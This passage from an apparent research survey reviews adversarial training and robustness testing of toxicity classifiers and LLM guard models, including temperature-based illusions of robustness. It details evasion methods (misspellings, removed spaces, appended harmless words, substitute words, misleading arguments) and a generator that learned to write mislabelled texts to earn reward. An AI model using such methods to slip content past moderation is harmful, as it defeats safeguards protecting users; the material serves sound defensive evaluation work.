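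It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using adversarial texts. English made up 81% of the seed data but 13% of the texts generated in the first round, and the largest improvements were in Spanish and German. Additional text in those languages might have helped whether or not it fooled the classifier. The paper doesn't include a comparison with the same number of generated texts chosen at random, which would settle this. Deng and colleagues also didn't attack the finished guard model, so their results show that it moderates existing test prompts better, not that it is more robust.

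### Sorting texts by difficulty

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt the two-player method to Chinese. They train their guard model, also called CHILLGuard, from scratch in each of three stages. The first stage uses a seed set of 405,007 texts. The second adds four rewrites of each seed, produced by an untrained generator. They then train the generator using the second model's errors, and its new rewrites replace the old ones in the final model's training data.

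To train the generator, the program sorts rewrites by whether they fooled the classifier and whether the generator's original version rated their quality at least 3 out of 5. The preferred rewrite in each pair is, where possible, a good one that fools the classifier. But the rules also allow a poor rewrite that fools the classifier to be preferred to a good one that doesn't. Such pairs, which DuoGuard doesn't have, may reward the generator for garbling a text or changing its label.

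CHILLGuard also varies β during training, multiplying it by σ(R) / σ(R̄), where R is the average amount by which the generator already favours the preferred texts in a batch and R̄ is the running average of R. With R̄ = 0, a batch at R = 1 gets 1.46 times the usual β, and a batch at R = −1 gets 0.54 times. A smaller β lets the generator change more on pairs it hasn't yet learned. This adjustment depends on how difficult the pairs are for the generator, so it doesn't use the classifier's uncertainty either.

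The table shows overall F1 on CHILLGuard's own test set:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed texts only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| + rewrites by the untrained generator | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| + rewrites after ordinary DPO instead | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| + rewrites after DPO with varying β instead | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Retraining on the first rewrites, which did not use the classifier's errors, raised scores by 5.5 to 13.6 points. Training the generator on those errors added another 4 to 5 points with the varying β, but with ordinary DPO it lowered the smallest model's score by almost 5 points. The two methods differed by 10 points for that model and only about 1 for the others, so one poor training run might explain much of the gap. The test set also contains rewritten prompts from the same data pipeline, so part of every gain may come from learning the style of the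 rewrites.

### Hard samples as disagreement

GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, comes closer to using uncertainty than the other systems in this group. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, first trained it on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then had it answer each example several times, with enough randomness that the answers could differ. An example is "hard" if at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong. The hard examples are therefore ones on which the model's answers differ, although identifying them also requires the correct label.

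For each hard sample, the program takes one correct answer with its reasoning as the preferred text and one wrong answer as the rejected one, and trains the guard model itself by DPO. Each sample has the weight

α = 1 + Norm(number of wrong answers − number of correct answers)

where Norm scales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the scaling is linear and the model answers four times, a sample with three wrong answers gets a weight of 1.2 and one with a single wrong answer gets 0.8. Both splits have the same entropy, 0.81 bits, so the weight favours errors over uncertainty as such. Three more versions of the model, trained on different parts of the data, contribute hard samples of their own.

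This stage raised the average F1 over three moderation tasks by 0.7 to 1.0 points, for example from 83.3 to 84.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The extra hard samples from the other three versions accounted for about half of that gain or more. The borderline cases all come from existing datasets, so training on them gives little evidence about new attacks. GuardReasoner also can't learn in this stage from an example it gets wrong every time, because there is no correct answer to prefer.

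In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) select examples by their loss on a guard model with only 300 million parameters. After training the model, they discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which are likely to include wrong labels. From the rest, they keep those with above-average loss. A larger language model learns from these examples and writes new ones.

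The rules lead to quite different choices. Suppose four toxic texts reach each system, all with trustworthy labels, and that the average loss is 0.7 and the 20% cut-off lies at 2:

| Toxicity score | Loss | DuoGuard's generator | GuardReasoner | Apple's guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | learns to avoid it | rarely selects it | leaves it out |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | learns to avoid it | usually selects it | leaves it out |
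| 0.40 | 0.92 | learns to imitate it | usually selects it | selects it |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | learns to imitate it | rarely selects it | discards it |

The text in the last row matters most for robustness, provided its label is right. GuardReasoner and Apple's selection rule both leave out such texts. Apple's rule does so as a side effect of avoiding mislabelled ones.

### When the generator learns to mislabel

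Ilin and colleagues then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's loss on each new text as the reward. The generator soon wrote unsafe texts when asked for safe ones, and safe texts when asked for unsafe ones. A good classifier has a very high loss on a friendly thank-you note labeled "unsafe", so the generator earned a very high reward for writing one. The reward therefore most encouraged the examples with the highest loss, which the selection rule had discarded as suspect.

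The effect appears on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to chatbots. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Training | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, no texts from the generator | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| + texts from a generator trained on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
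| + a round of rewards for the classifier's loss | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| + a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

In the first step, F1 fell while AUPR rose, so the classifier ranked prompts better but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. After the second round of rewards, both measures were below their starting values, and changing the threshold would not improve the ranking. However, the first step raised F1 on three other test sets by 0.02 to 0.035.

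Training with REINFORCE or PPO failed in a more obvious way, with the generator collapsing into repeated fragments when its rewards were too similar.

A simple filter worked much better. In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues trained a classifier on a million generated texts, and it had an F1 of 0.55 on ToxicChat. When they kept only the generated texts whose vectors were close to those of real examples of the same class, F1 rose to 0.77. That is higher than at any stage of the adversarial training, though the experiments used different training data. This kind of filter removes both mislabelled and strange texts, but it would also remove new kinds of attack unlike anything in the real data.

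Human checks can also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues asked three people to relabel the examples that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, and showed them the model's verdicts and explanations. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while the same corrections raised Llama Guard 3's F1 by only 0.9 points. Some of GuardReasoner's apparent errors were evidently mistakes in the datasets. But nobody rechecked the examples where it agreed with a wrong label, and its explanations may have swayed the annotators, so the 89.9 is probably too high.

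### Attacks that resemble human ones

Generated texts need to resemble what people write, as well as have correct labels. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues at Google Research (2023) asked whether training on synthetic attacks protects a classifier against human attackers. They used datasets built in rounds, in which people write texts to fool a classifier, researchers retrain it, and people attack the new version.

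Their generator learns from the attacks humans wrote in one round. In the simpler method, it receives the label and the first half of a hateful or harmless comment and learns to write the second half. The other method adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. The generator tends to remix the originals. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in a county with another that also mentions a mountain resort to produce the claim that the resort's population had grown. Neither method rewards the generator for fooling the target classifier or making it uncertain.

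Sinha and colleagues compared a classifier trained only on the human attacks with one that also learned from the imitations:

| Task and measure | Attacks | Human attacks only | With imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (AUC) | current round | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hate speech (AUC) | a later round | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | current round | 44.1% | 50.1% |
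| Same task | next round | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| Same task | round after that | 29.4% | 40.2% |

The imitations helped in every case, and the methods worked with as few as 500 human examples. For hate speech, most of the benefit was on the round that the generator had imitated. The gains on later rounds were larger for the sentence task, which has three possible answers, but they only raised accuracy from about chance to 7 to 10 points above it.

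Retraining on attacks that didn't learn from human examples reduced robustness, according to the paper's abstract. The claim in its list of contributions is weaker, that such attacks don't necessarily improve robustness. Both claims count against using word-swapping attacks as training data. A classifier trained on synonym swaps learns to resist those swaps, but people make much larger edits and copy each other's successes.

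Sinha and colleagues also found that neither a high attack success rate nor a low rate of label errors predicts whether an attack makes good training data. Wrong labels can still do harm, but texts with few label errors can also be useless for training. For example, a generator that changes one unimportant word almost always keeps the label, but the classifier learns almost nothing from its texts.

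### Forgetting, and errors on ordinary text

A network that trains only on new examples tends to lose some of what it learned from earlier ones, because the updates change weights that both depend on. A classifier can therefore become vulnerable again to earlier attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Deng and colleagues guard against this by keeping the misclassified texts from every round and retraining from scratch. CHILLGuard also starts from scratch, but its final training set leaves out the previous stage's rewrites, so the new rewrites have to provide any protection the old ones gave. Apple's classifier continued training on 10,000 new texts at a time, so forgetting may have contributed to its decline on ToxicChat, along with the wrong labels.

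Adding generated attacks to the training data can change the balance of classes, even when the old data is kept. Suppose 10% of the original training texts are toxic, and the program adds enough missed toxic texts to raise the share to 50%. The odds that a text is toxic, before the classifier reads it, rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. If the added texts resemble the toxic ones already there, a comment that used to score 0.20 (odds of 1:4) now scores 0.69 (odds of 9:4). At a threshold of 0.5, the platform would start removing it. Adding harmless texts that caused false alarms, or using ordinary posts to choose a new threshold, can correct the shift.

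Wrong labels teach the classifier that particular harmless words are toxic, and changing the threshold can't undo that damage. Either kind of damage can stay hidden if researchers report only results on attacks. For example, one version of ToxicTrap's retraining made the classifier harder to attack but lowered its F1 on ordinary tweets.

### Why every new classifier needs a fresh attack

Testing a retrained classifier on the old attacks overstates its robustness, because the attacker picked texts that fooled the earlier classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 generated texts wrong. A second classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, also gets 200 wrong, but only 150 of them are the same texts. The second classifier is therefore right on 25% of the texts that fooled the first, even though it had no adversarial training and an attacker who searched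 again would find just as many errors.

Sinha and colleagues note a similar limit in the later rounds of their study. People had written the attacks in those rounds against other models, often larger ones, and nobody attacked the classifiers trained on the imitations. The gains show that the new classifiers handle a fixed set of later attacks better, but they don't show how long a person would need to find a way around them.

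Running a fresh attack takes time. In one round of DuoGuard's training, it took about 10 hours to train the classifier, 48 hours to generate texts and 16 hours to train the generator, on hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100 chips. The result also needs careful interpretation, since a search guided by the classifier's scores may fail only because retraining has made those scores extreme. The apparent gain in robustness can then disappear when the scores are recalibrated.

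In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors looked for injuries that it missed, some of them using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on what the contractors found and had them attack it again. The contractors could still find errors, but the average time to find one roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary continuations did not suffer.

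## Why a classifier can look robust when its scores carry no information

A search that follows a classifier's score can fail because the classifier has few weaknesses, or because the score barely changes from one text to the next. The attack success rate is low in both cases. Raina and colleagues changed one number in the formula for the score and made a classifier seem three times as robust, although it labelled every text as before.

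### Extreme scores, same labels

The number is the temperature T, which divides each logit before the softmax:

p(c) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature makes the probabilities more extreme, and a higher one makes them more even. The table shows the score for "toxic" of three comments, one of which is the walnut comment with its logit gap of 2:

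| Temperature | Gap of 2 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At T = 0.01 the classifier's confidence in its label is practically 1 for all three comments, even the two that originally scored near 0.5. The labels are the same because no score has crossed 0.5, but they could change with another threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, for example, a platform would leave the middle comment up at T = 1 and remove it at T = 0.1, unless it adjusted the threshold too.

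Now take the earlier review, "The soup was bland and the service slow". TextFooler fooled the classifier by replacing "bland" with "insipid" and then "slow" with "unhurried". These are the (invented) scores for "negative" at two temperatures:

| Text submitted | T = 1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 1 |
| Without "bland" | 0.61 | 1 |
| With "insipid" only | 0.70 | 1 |
| With "unhurried" only | 0.82 | 1 |
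| With both | 0.41 | 0 |

At T = 0.01, the first four scores are so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1. Deleting "bland" seems to make no difference, so the program can't rank the words. It tries "insipid" and then "unhurried", but drops each because the score doesn't fall, so it never submits the text with both words, which would still fool the classifier.

Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of the scores, which makes an edit's effect hard to measure. But when TextFooler attacks a two-class classifier, a narrow range alone shouldn't make the search fail. The score always rises with the gap between the logits, so changing the temperature doesn't change which of two texts scores higher, and with unlimited precision the search would take the same path. Rounding is therefore the likelier cause. In the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use,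 any score within about 0.00000003 of 1 is rounded to 1, so texts with different logits can get the same score.

Raina and colleagues' own measurements fit this. They used TextFooler's method to rank the words of each review, once for an ordinary classifier and once for the same classifier at a very low temperature. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

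A low temperature can also shrink gradients almost to zero. The slope of the score with respect to the logit gap is p(1 − p)/T, which for the walnut comment is 0.105 at T = 1 and 0.00000002 at T = 0.1. Researchers who work on images call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines a defence as masking gradients if it leaves an attacker without useful ones, and lists numerical instability among the causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives softmax outputs stuck at their extremes as an example.

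### Recalibrating before the attack

Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa with short film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. An evaluator who has the logits can undo the effect in three steps:

1. Choose the temperature that minimises −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i; T) on labelled validation texts, where y_i is the correct label of text x_i.
2. Run the attack on the classifier at this temperature.
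3. Submit the resulting texts to the original classifier.

The last step works because the temperature doesn't affect the labels, so a text that fools the rescaled classifier also fools the original. The table gives accuracy under four attacks, in percent. PWWS swaps synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells words. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 89.0% in every row.

| Version of the classifier | TextFooler | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
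|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident (low temperature) | 54.4 | 37.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 17.8 | 31.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Underconfident (high temperature) | 21.0 | 31.2 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 21.9 | 31.5 | 27.6 | 31.5 |

Recalibration removed all of the apparent gain against TextFooler and nearly all of it against the other attacks. Raina and colleagues call such a gain an illusion of robustness. The gain also appeared with RoBERTa and BERT, and it was larger on news topics, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

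A high temperature had a much weaker effect on film reviews. The underconfident classifier's average confidence was 50.00007%. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so about a dozen values fit between 0.5 and that average. This scale is crude, but apparently enough to guide a search.

Recalibration didn't help with the underconfident version because it left the average confidence at 50.00004%, no closer to the accuracy of 89%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature, which here lies between 0 and 1, is harder for gradient descent to find. So they tried a slower method that attacks the validation texts at several temperatures and picks the one at which the classifier does worst. With that temperature, accuracy fell back to 17.8% under TextFooler and 22.0% under DeepWordBug.

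### How training can cause the illusion by accident

Training can make a classifier extremely confident even if nobody sets a low temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this in DDi, an adversarial training method from computer vision that combines the gradients of several attacks. DDi rescales every gradient to the same length before updating the weights. When they replaced the rescaling with a cap on gradient length, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 97.16%, about the same as with ordinary training.

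A plausible reason is that normalisation keeps the updates large, so the gaps between the logits keep growing. Without it, the gradients and updates would normally shrink as the classifier became sure of its training examples.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. PGD is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss. This is faster than writing new texts.

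| Training | Average confidence | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

A classifier trained without attacks appeared more than twice as robust as one trained with PGD, only because of how the program scaled its updates. The PGD classifier's real gain of 2 points remained after recalibration.

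The illusion can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Raina and colleagues trained versions of DDi with 3 or 7 search steps per attack. Under PWWS, the 3-step version seemed more robust, with an accuracy of 61.1% compared with 40.1% for the 7-step version. After recalibration, the 3-step version was less accurate, at 23.1% compared with 31.2%.

### An average confidence of 86%

In the same experiments, the ordinary classifier's average confidence was 97% on the original reviews and 86% on the adversarial texts from PWWS. The 86% average may include reviews on which the attack failed, because the paper states only that PWWS attacked the test set. It therefore may not measure the classifier's confidence in wrong labels.

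The 86.0% average confidence could cover all the reviews or only the successful attacks, but either way the classifier's errors were confident on average. It got 11.0% of the reviews wrong before the attack and still got 20.4% right after it, so the attack flipped the remaining 68.5%. If the average covers all the reviews, then even with 100% confidence on every review that didn't flip, the flipped ones must average (86.0 − 31.5) / 0.685, or about 80%. If it covers only successful attacks, they average 86%. TextFooler-style searches stop as soon as the label changes, so a single swap can evidently move a text well past the decision boundary.

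The average doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence was around 0.86 on most texts or near 0.6 on some and near 1 on others. The average also depends on the temperature. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated the overconfident version of this classifier, its average confidence was 90% on ordinary reviews and 76% on adversarial ones. Some of the confident "errors" may also be correct, since nobody checked whether readers would still give the altered reviews their original labels.

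### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also used temperature to try to make classifiers genuinely more robust. They divided the logits by a large temperature T during training and removed the division afterwards. A probability of 0.95 for the correct class requires a logit gap of 2.9 at T = 1 but 589 at T = 200, so training pushes the logits much further apart.

This creates the illusion too. On film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% after training at T = 200, but only 26.8% after recalibration. Compared with 18.8% for a classifier trained at T = 1, the real gain is 8 points, about a fifth of the apparent one. The results below all come after recalibration:

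| Task | Training temperature | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 200 | 88.6 → 87.6 | 18.8 → 26.8 |
| Emotions in tweets | 20 | 92.7 → 92.8 | 6.5 → 6.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 200 | 92.7 → 85.7 | 6.5 → 11.8 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 100 | 93.2 → 92.8 | 20.7 → 23.0 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 10 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 38.8 → 43.9 |

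The method takes little compute and lowered ordinary accuracy by only one point on film reviews, but the classifier still got nearly three quarters of the attacked reviews wrong. On tweets, the method brought no gain at T = 20 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 points at T = 200. On news topics, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.5% to 23.5% at T = 20. With about a tenth of the news data, that accuracy rose from 32.3% to 38.3% at T = 10, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

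Raina and colleagues suggest that larger logit gaps make the label harder to flip, but they leave a proper explanation to future work. Larger gaps can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by 200 would widen the gaps without changing any predicted label. The label becomes harder to flip only if the gap grows faster than the amount by which a word swap moves the logits.

They also report gains from combining high temperatures with four kinds of adversarial training. The high-temperature models used normalised gradients, but for three of the four kinds, the comparison figures match, to the second decimal, those of models trained without them. Those three comparisons may therefore reflect changes in both temperature and normalisation.

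### What a robustness test should include

An evaluator with access to the logits should recalibrate the classifier before searching, then check that the recalibration worked. The simplest check is whether the average confidence on ordinary texts is close to the accuracy. The calibration errors printed in the paper can't be relied on for this. They include an expected calibration error (ECE) of 49% for the ordinary classifier, but with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 89%, the ECE can't exceed about 14%.

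A classifier that is 60% confident about every text and right on 60% of them has an ECE of zero, but a search can't use its scores to choose between edits because they never change. The evaluator should therefore check both calibration and how much the scores vary when the text changes.

A single attack can give a misleading result even when the scores are informative. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that A2T succeeded on 25.4% of texts and TextFooler on 66.7% against the same BERT classifier. Attacks also differ in how clearly they reveal false robustness. BAE's results changed by only 6 points when the scores became extreme, perhaps because a single replacement from a language model is often enough to flip the label. The most useful figure is the share of texts on which every attack fails.

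Attacks that don't need the target's scores provide a check on those that do. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) treats it as a warning sign if attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them. The same reasoning applies to transfer attacks, which find adversarial texts on one classifier and submit them to another. Texts that fooled the ordinary DeBERTa classifier reduced the DDi classifier's accuracy to 52.5% with TextFooler and 48.5% with DeepWordBug. Attacking DDi directly, without recalibration, left it at 56.5% and 66.7%. The transfer attacks did better without using DDi's scores, which suggests that the scores were misleading the direct attacks. But direct attacks with recalibration reduced accuracy to about 18% and 23%, so the transfer attacks understated DDi's vulnerability.

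Label-only attacks don't use the scores, so temperature has no effect on them. As Formento and colleagues describe, they typically change many words until the label flips, then restore as much of the original wording as they can while the label stays wrong. *LBA* (2026) tries to do this with few queries. In an evaluation by GPT-4o, its altered texts had the best results of five label-only attacks for preserving meaning (66% for film reviews, 87% for news), but only 38% and 16% for fluency. A classifier may withstand such an attack by chance or because the attack ran out of queries.

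Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined five signs of gradient masking that researchers had begun to use as a definitive test. They built a counterexample that showed none of them, even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking.

### Classifiers built on large language models

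Raina and colleagues tested only BERT-family models and left large language models as an open question. An outside evaluator can't recalibrate large language models in the same way without their logits. If a service returns a probability p, the evaluator can compute the logit gap as ln(p / (1 − p)), unless the service has rounded p to 1.

Confidence expressed in words can be just as coarse. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) found that it tends to collapse to a few values, such as 0%, 50% or 99%. The paper still reports effective attacks guided by the models' own assessments, using 5 to 450 queries on average. The attack by Formento and colleagues, which is guided by stated confidence, beat the label-only attacks, so testing with labels alone would have made the models look more robust than they are.

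Their calibration results also show that a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is a poor guide to the answer. On yes-or-no questions, Llama-3-8B had an ECE of only 4.9% but an AUC of 0.66. On film reviews, its ECE was higher, at 12.6%, but its AUC was 0.97.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their main target was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which trained it to give calibrated probabilities. A second language model proposed most of the edits, and the program used Jev's probabilities to guide the next round. These are the shares of Jev's correct decisions that different attacks flipped:

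| Attack | Flipped |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Misspellings and other character edits | 24.1% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Average over all twelve methods | 46.3% |

For 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly, at least one of the methods worked. A test limited to synonyms would have missed most of this weakness, so a robustness test needs different kinds of attacks.

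The 9.1% for synonyms may reflect real robustness, but the experiment can't rule out that Jev only looked robust. In one printed example, Jev's confidence stayed at 1.00 after synonym edits, which would leave a search with no signal to follow. Hu and colleagues didn't rescale the probabilities before searching. The same altered texts flipped only 3% to 10% of decisions by eight open models, but nobody ran a new search against those models.

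Across all methods, the texts made for Jev flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of the open models' correct decisions. Since the texts were fixed in advance, extreme scores couldn't have protected these models. On a sample of questions put to Jev itself, the generator's first proposal flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%, although part of that gain comes from having more attempts.

Hu and colleagues also controlled for two other sources of error. Language models can answer the same request differently, so the researchers re-sent the unchanged questions and found that only 0.17% of the answers were wrong. They also had language models check whether each edit had changed the correct answer. This check removed 28% of the altered texts. It mattered most for an attack that adds wrong options very similar to the right one, lowering its success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%. People didn't review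 all the remaining texts, so some invalid ones may have passed.

Evaluators also need to state which number they use as the confidence, since a service may return more than one. For example, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) takes the model gpt-6-luna's confidence from its label probabilities, although the service also returns a separate confidence value.

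Training a model to be better calibrated doesn't seem to make it more robust. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of an open model that differed only in an extra stage of reinforcement learning aimed at calibration. The same altered texts flipped 45.7% of each version's correct decisions.

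## What attacks on hate-speech and toxicity classifiers have shown

Extreme scores can stall an attack guided by them, but they don't protect against someone who disguises an insult without looking at the score. Researchers have attacked toxicity classifiers both with and without using their scores. The edits that work suggest that these classifiers depend heavily on particular words in their usual spelling.

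### Early tests of Perspective

Perspective is a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested the service soon after its launch, using nine insulting sentences from its demonstration website. They changed the spelling of the insulting words and checked how the score changed. In a separate test, they added negations, such as changing a sentence that called some voters idiots to say that they were not idiots.

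| Version of the nine sentences | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79–91% | 85% |
| Insulting words misspelled | 2–20% | 14% |
| Insults negated | 65–84% | 76% |

The scores were wrong in both cases, because a reader would still understand the misspelled insults and would find most of the negated sentences harmless. The scores evidently depended on the insulting word and hardly at all on "not". A misspelling that lowered one sentence's score also lowered the scores of others, so an attacker could collect such misspellings and reuse them without checking the score again.

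Google then updated the service, which made the misspellings less effective. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, submitted the same misspelled sentences, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94. But combining two other attacks lowered all nine scores to between 0.15 and 0.37. At the time, Perspective labelled comments scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

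### Attacks that need no score

In their main experiment, Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven research classifiers against six attacks. They fixed the attacks in advance, so the attacks did not use the classifiers' scores. Five of the classifiers treat each word as a unit, and two use short sequences of characters. The table shows F1 for the hateful class for one classifier of each type. These two classifiers were trained on different data, so the drops in F1 under attack are more informative than the F1 values themselves.

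| Attack | Character-based | Word-based | Word-based, retrained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words typical of harmless texts appended | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

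A word-based classifier replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker. If someone swaps two letters in "walnut", the classifier can't distinguish the result from any other unknown word, while a character-based classifier can still use some of the original fragments. If someone removes the spaces from a comment, the word-based classifier reads the whole comment as one unknown word, and retraining can't fix that. BERT and similar models split rare words into shorter pieces, so they fall somewhere between the two types.

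Appending words works for a different reason. A comment that contains an insult is insulting even if the rest of it is friendly, but a classifier that weighs all the words against each other lets the friendly words offset the insult.

The choice of training data mattered more than the type of network. Different networks did about equally well when trained on the same dataset. Each two-class classifier had an F1, averaged over the classes, of 0.70 to 0.86 on its own dataset but only 0.11 to 0.51 on the others. One classifier seemed unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones, with 89% correct compared with 23% to 40% for four others. However, its right answers were an accident of its small vocabulary. Over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from that vocabulary, and the classifier had learned to associate the "unknown" marker with harmless text.

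Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, also assumed that the attacker sees no score. Their program used 1.8 million publicly available comments labeled for toxicity to find the 50,000 words and other tokens most strongly associated with toxicity. It then disguised those words wherever they appeared in a comment and repeated some of the comment's harmless words at the end. The table shows each classifier's recall on toxic texts. ELMo and fastText are older ways of turning words into vectors.

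| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| fastText | 90% → 49% | 63% → 35% |
| ELMo | 89% → 57% | 60% → 35% |
| BERT | 91% → 60% | 72% → 34% |

BERT was the most robust classifier on the comments but had no advantage on tweets. Readers would probably still find most of the missed texts toxic. Ten people rated 200 comments, and Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in toxicity between the original and altered versions. However, the raters found the original more toxic in 14% of cases. Half of the comments were harmless to begin with, so this share could be as high as 28% among the toxic ones.

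Training on similarly altered texts helped against the attack but hurt performance on ordinary texts. Kurita and colleagues also trained a model to guess the original word from its letters and the surrounding text, since a word such as "duck" can be a disguised swear word or refer to the bird. This model handled disguised words better but remained vulnerable to the added harmless words. Combining it with BERT gave some protection against both.

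### Substitutes from deleted tweets

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, replaced offensive words instead of misspelling them, since a spell checker can undo many misspellings. They expected people who evade moderation to have already invented good substitutes. To find them, they collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that existing classifiers flagged as offensive. Some of the remaining 8.5 million had presumably offended users or human moderators without being flagged by a classifier, though others may have been deleted for unrelated reasons. They used these tweets to adjust a set of word vectors so that an offensive word's nearest neighbours would include more of the evasive terms.

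This is a transfer attack, guided by the score of a different classifier (the surrogate). The program ranks words as TextFooler does and tries up to 20 neighbours for each. The table shows the percentage of offensive tweets that each classifier caught, averaged over the surrogates:

| Target classifier | Before | Ordinary word vectors | Vectors adjusted on deleted tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 61 | 39 | 35 |
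| BERT, second version | 69 | 32 | 32 |
| Three older networks voting | 66 | 34 | 37 |
| Perspective | 68 | 39 | 41 |
| List of offensive words | 54 | 33 | 38 |

The attack roughly halved detection in most cases, but the deleted tweets helped little. Substitutes based on them did better against one classifier, equally well against another and slightly worse against the other three. The test set contains only 240 offensive tweets, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The first evasive word was on average the third-closest neighbour of an offensive word in the adjusted vectors and the eleventh-closest in the ordinary ones, but this may make little difference when a program can try all 20 neighbours.

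Rusert and colleagues also found that detection fell almost to zero when the program used the target's own score instead of a surrogate's. Access to the target's score therefore helps an attacker, but an attacker can also greatly reduce detection with a surrogate's score or, as Gröndahl's and Kurita's groups found, with no score at all.

### Choosing words from explanations

An attacker can use an explanation of a classifier's decision to choose which words to change. Kumbam, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, studied whether classifiers that are easier to explain are also easier to fool. In the 2023 preprint, they used LIME to score each word's contribution to the decision, then replaced the high-scoring words with synonyms. They attacked a smaller version of BERT and two older types of network, an LSTM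 and a CNN.

Of the three classifiers, the BERT model was the most robust and the CNN the least, and their order for explainability was the reverse. Three classifiers are too few to establish a general relationship between robustness and explainability, and BERT also differs from the other two in size and amount of training text. The attacks covered only sentences shorter than 100 characters.

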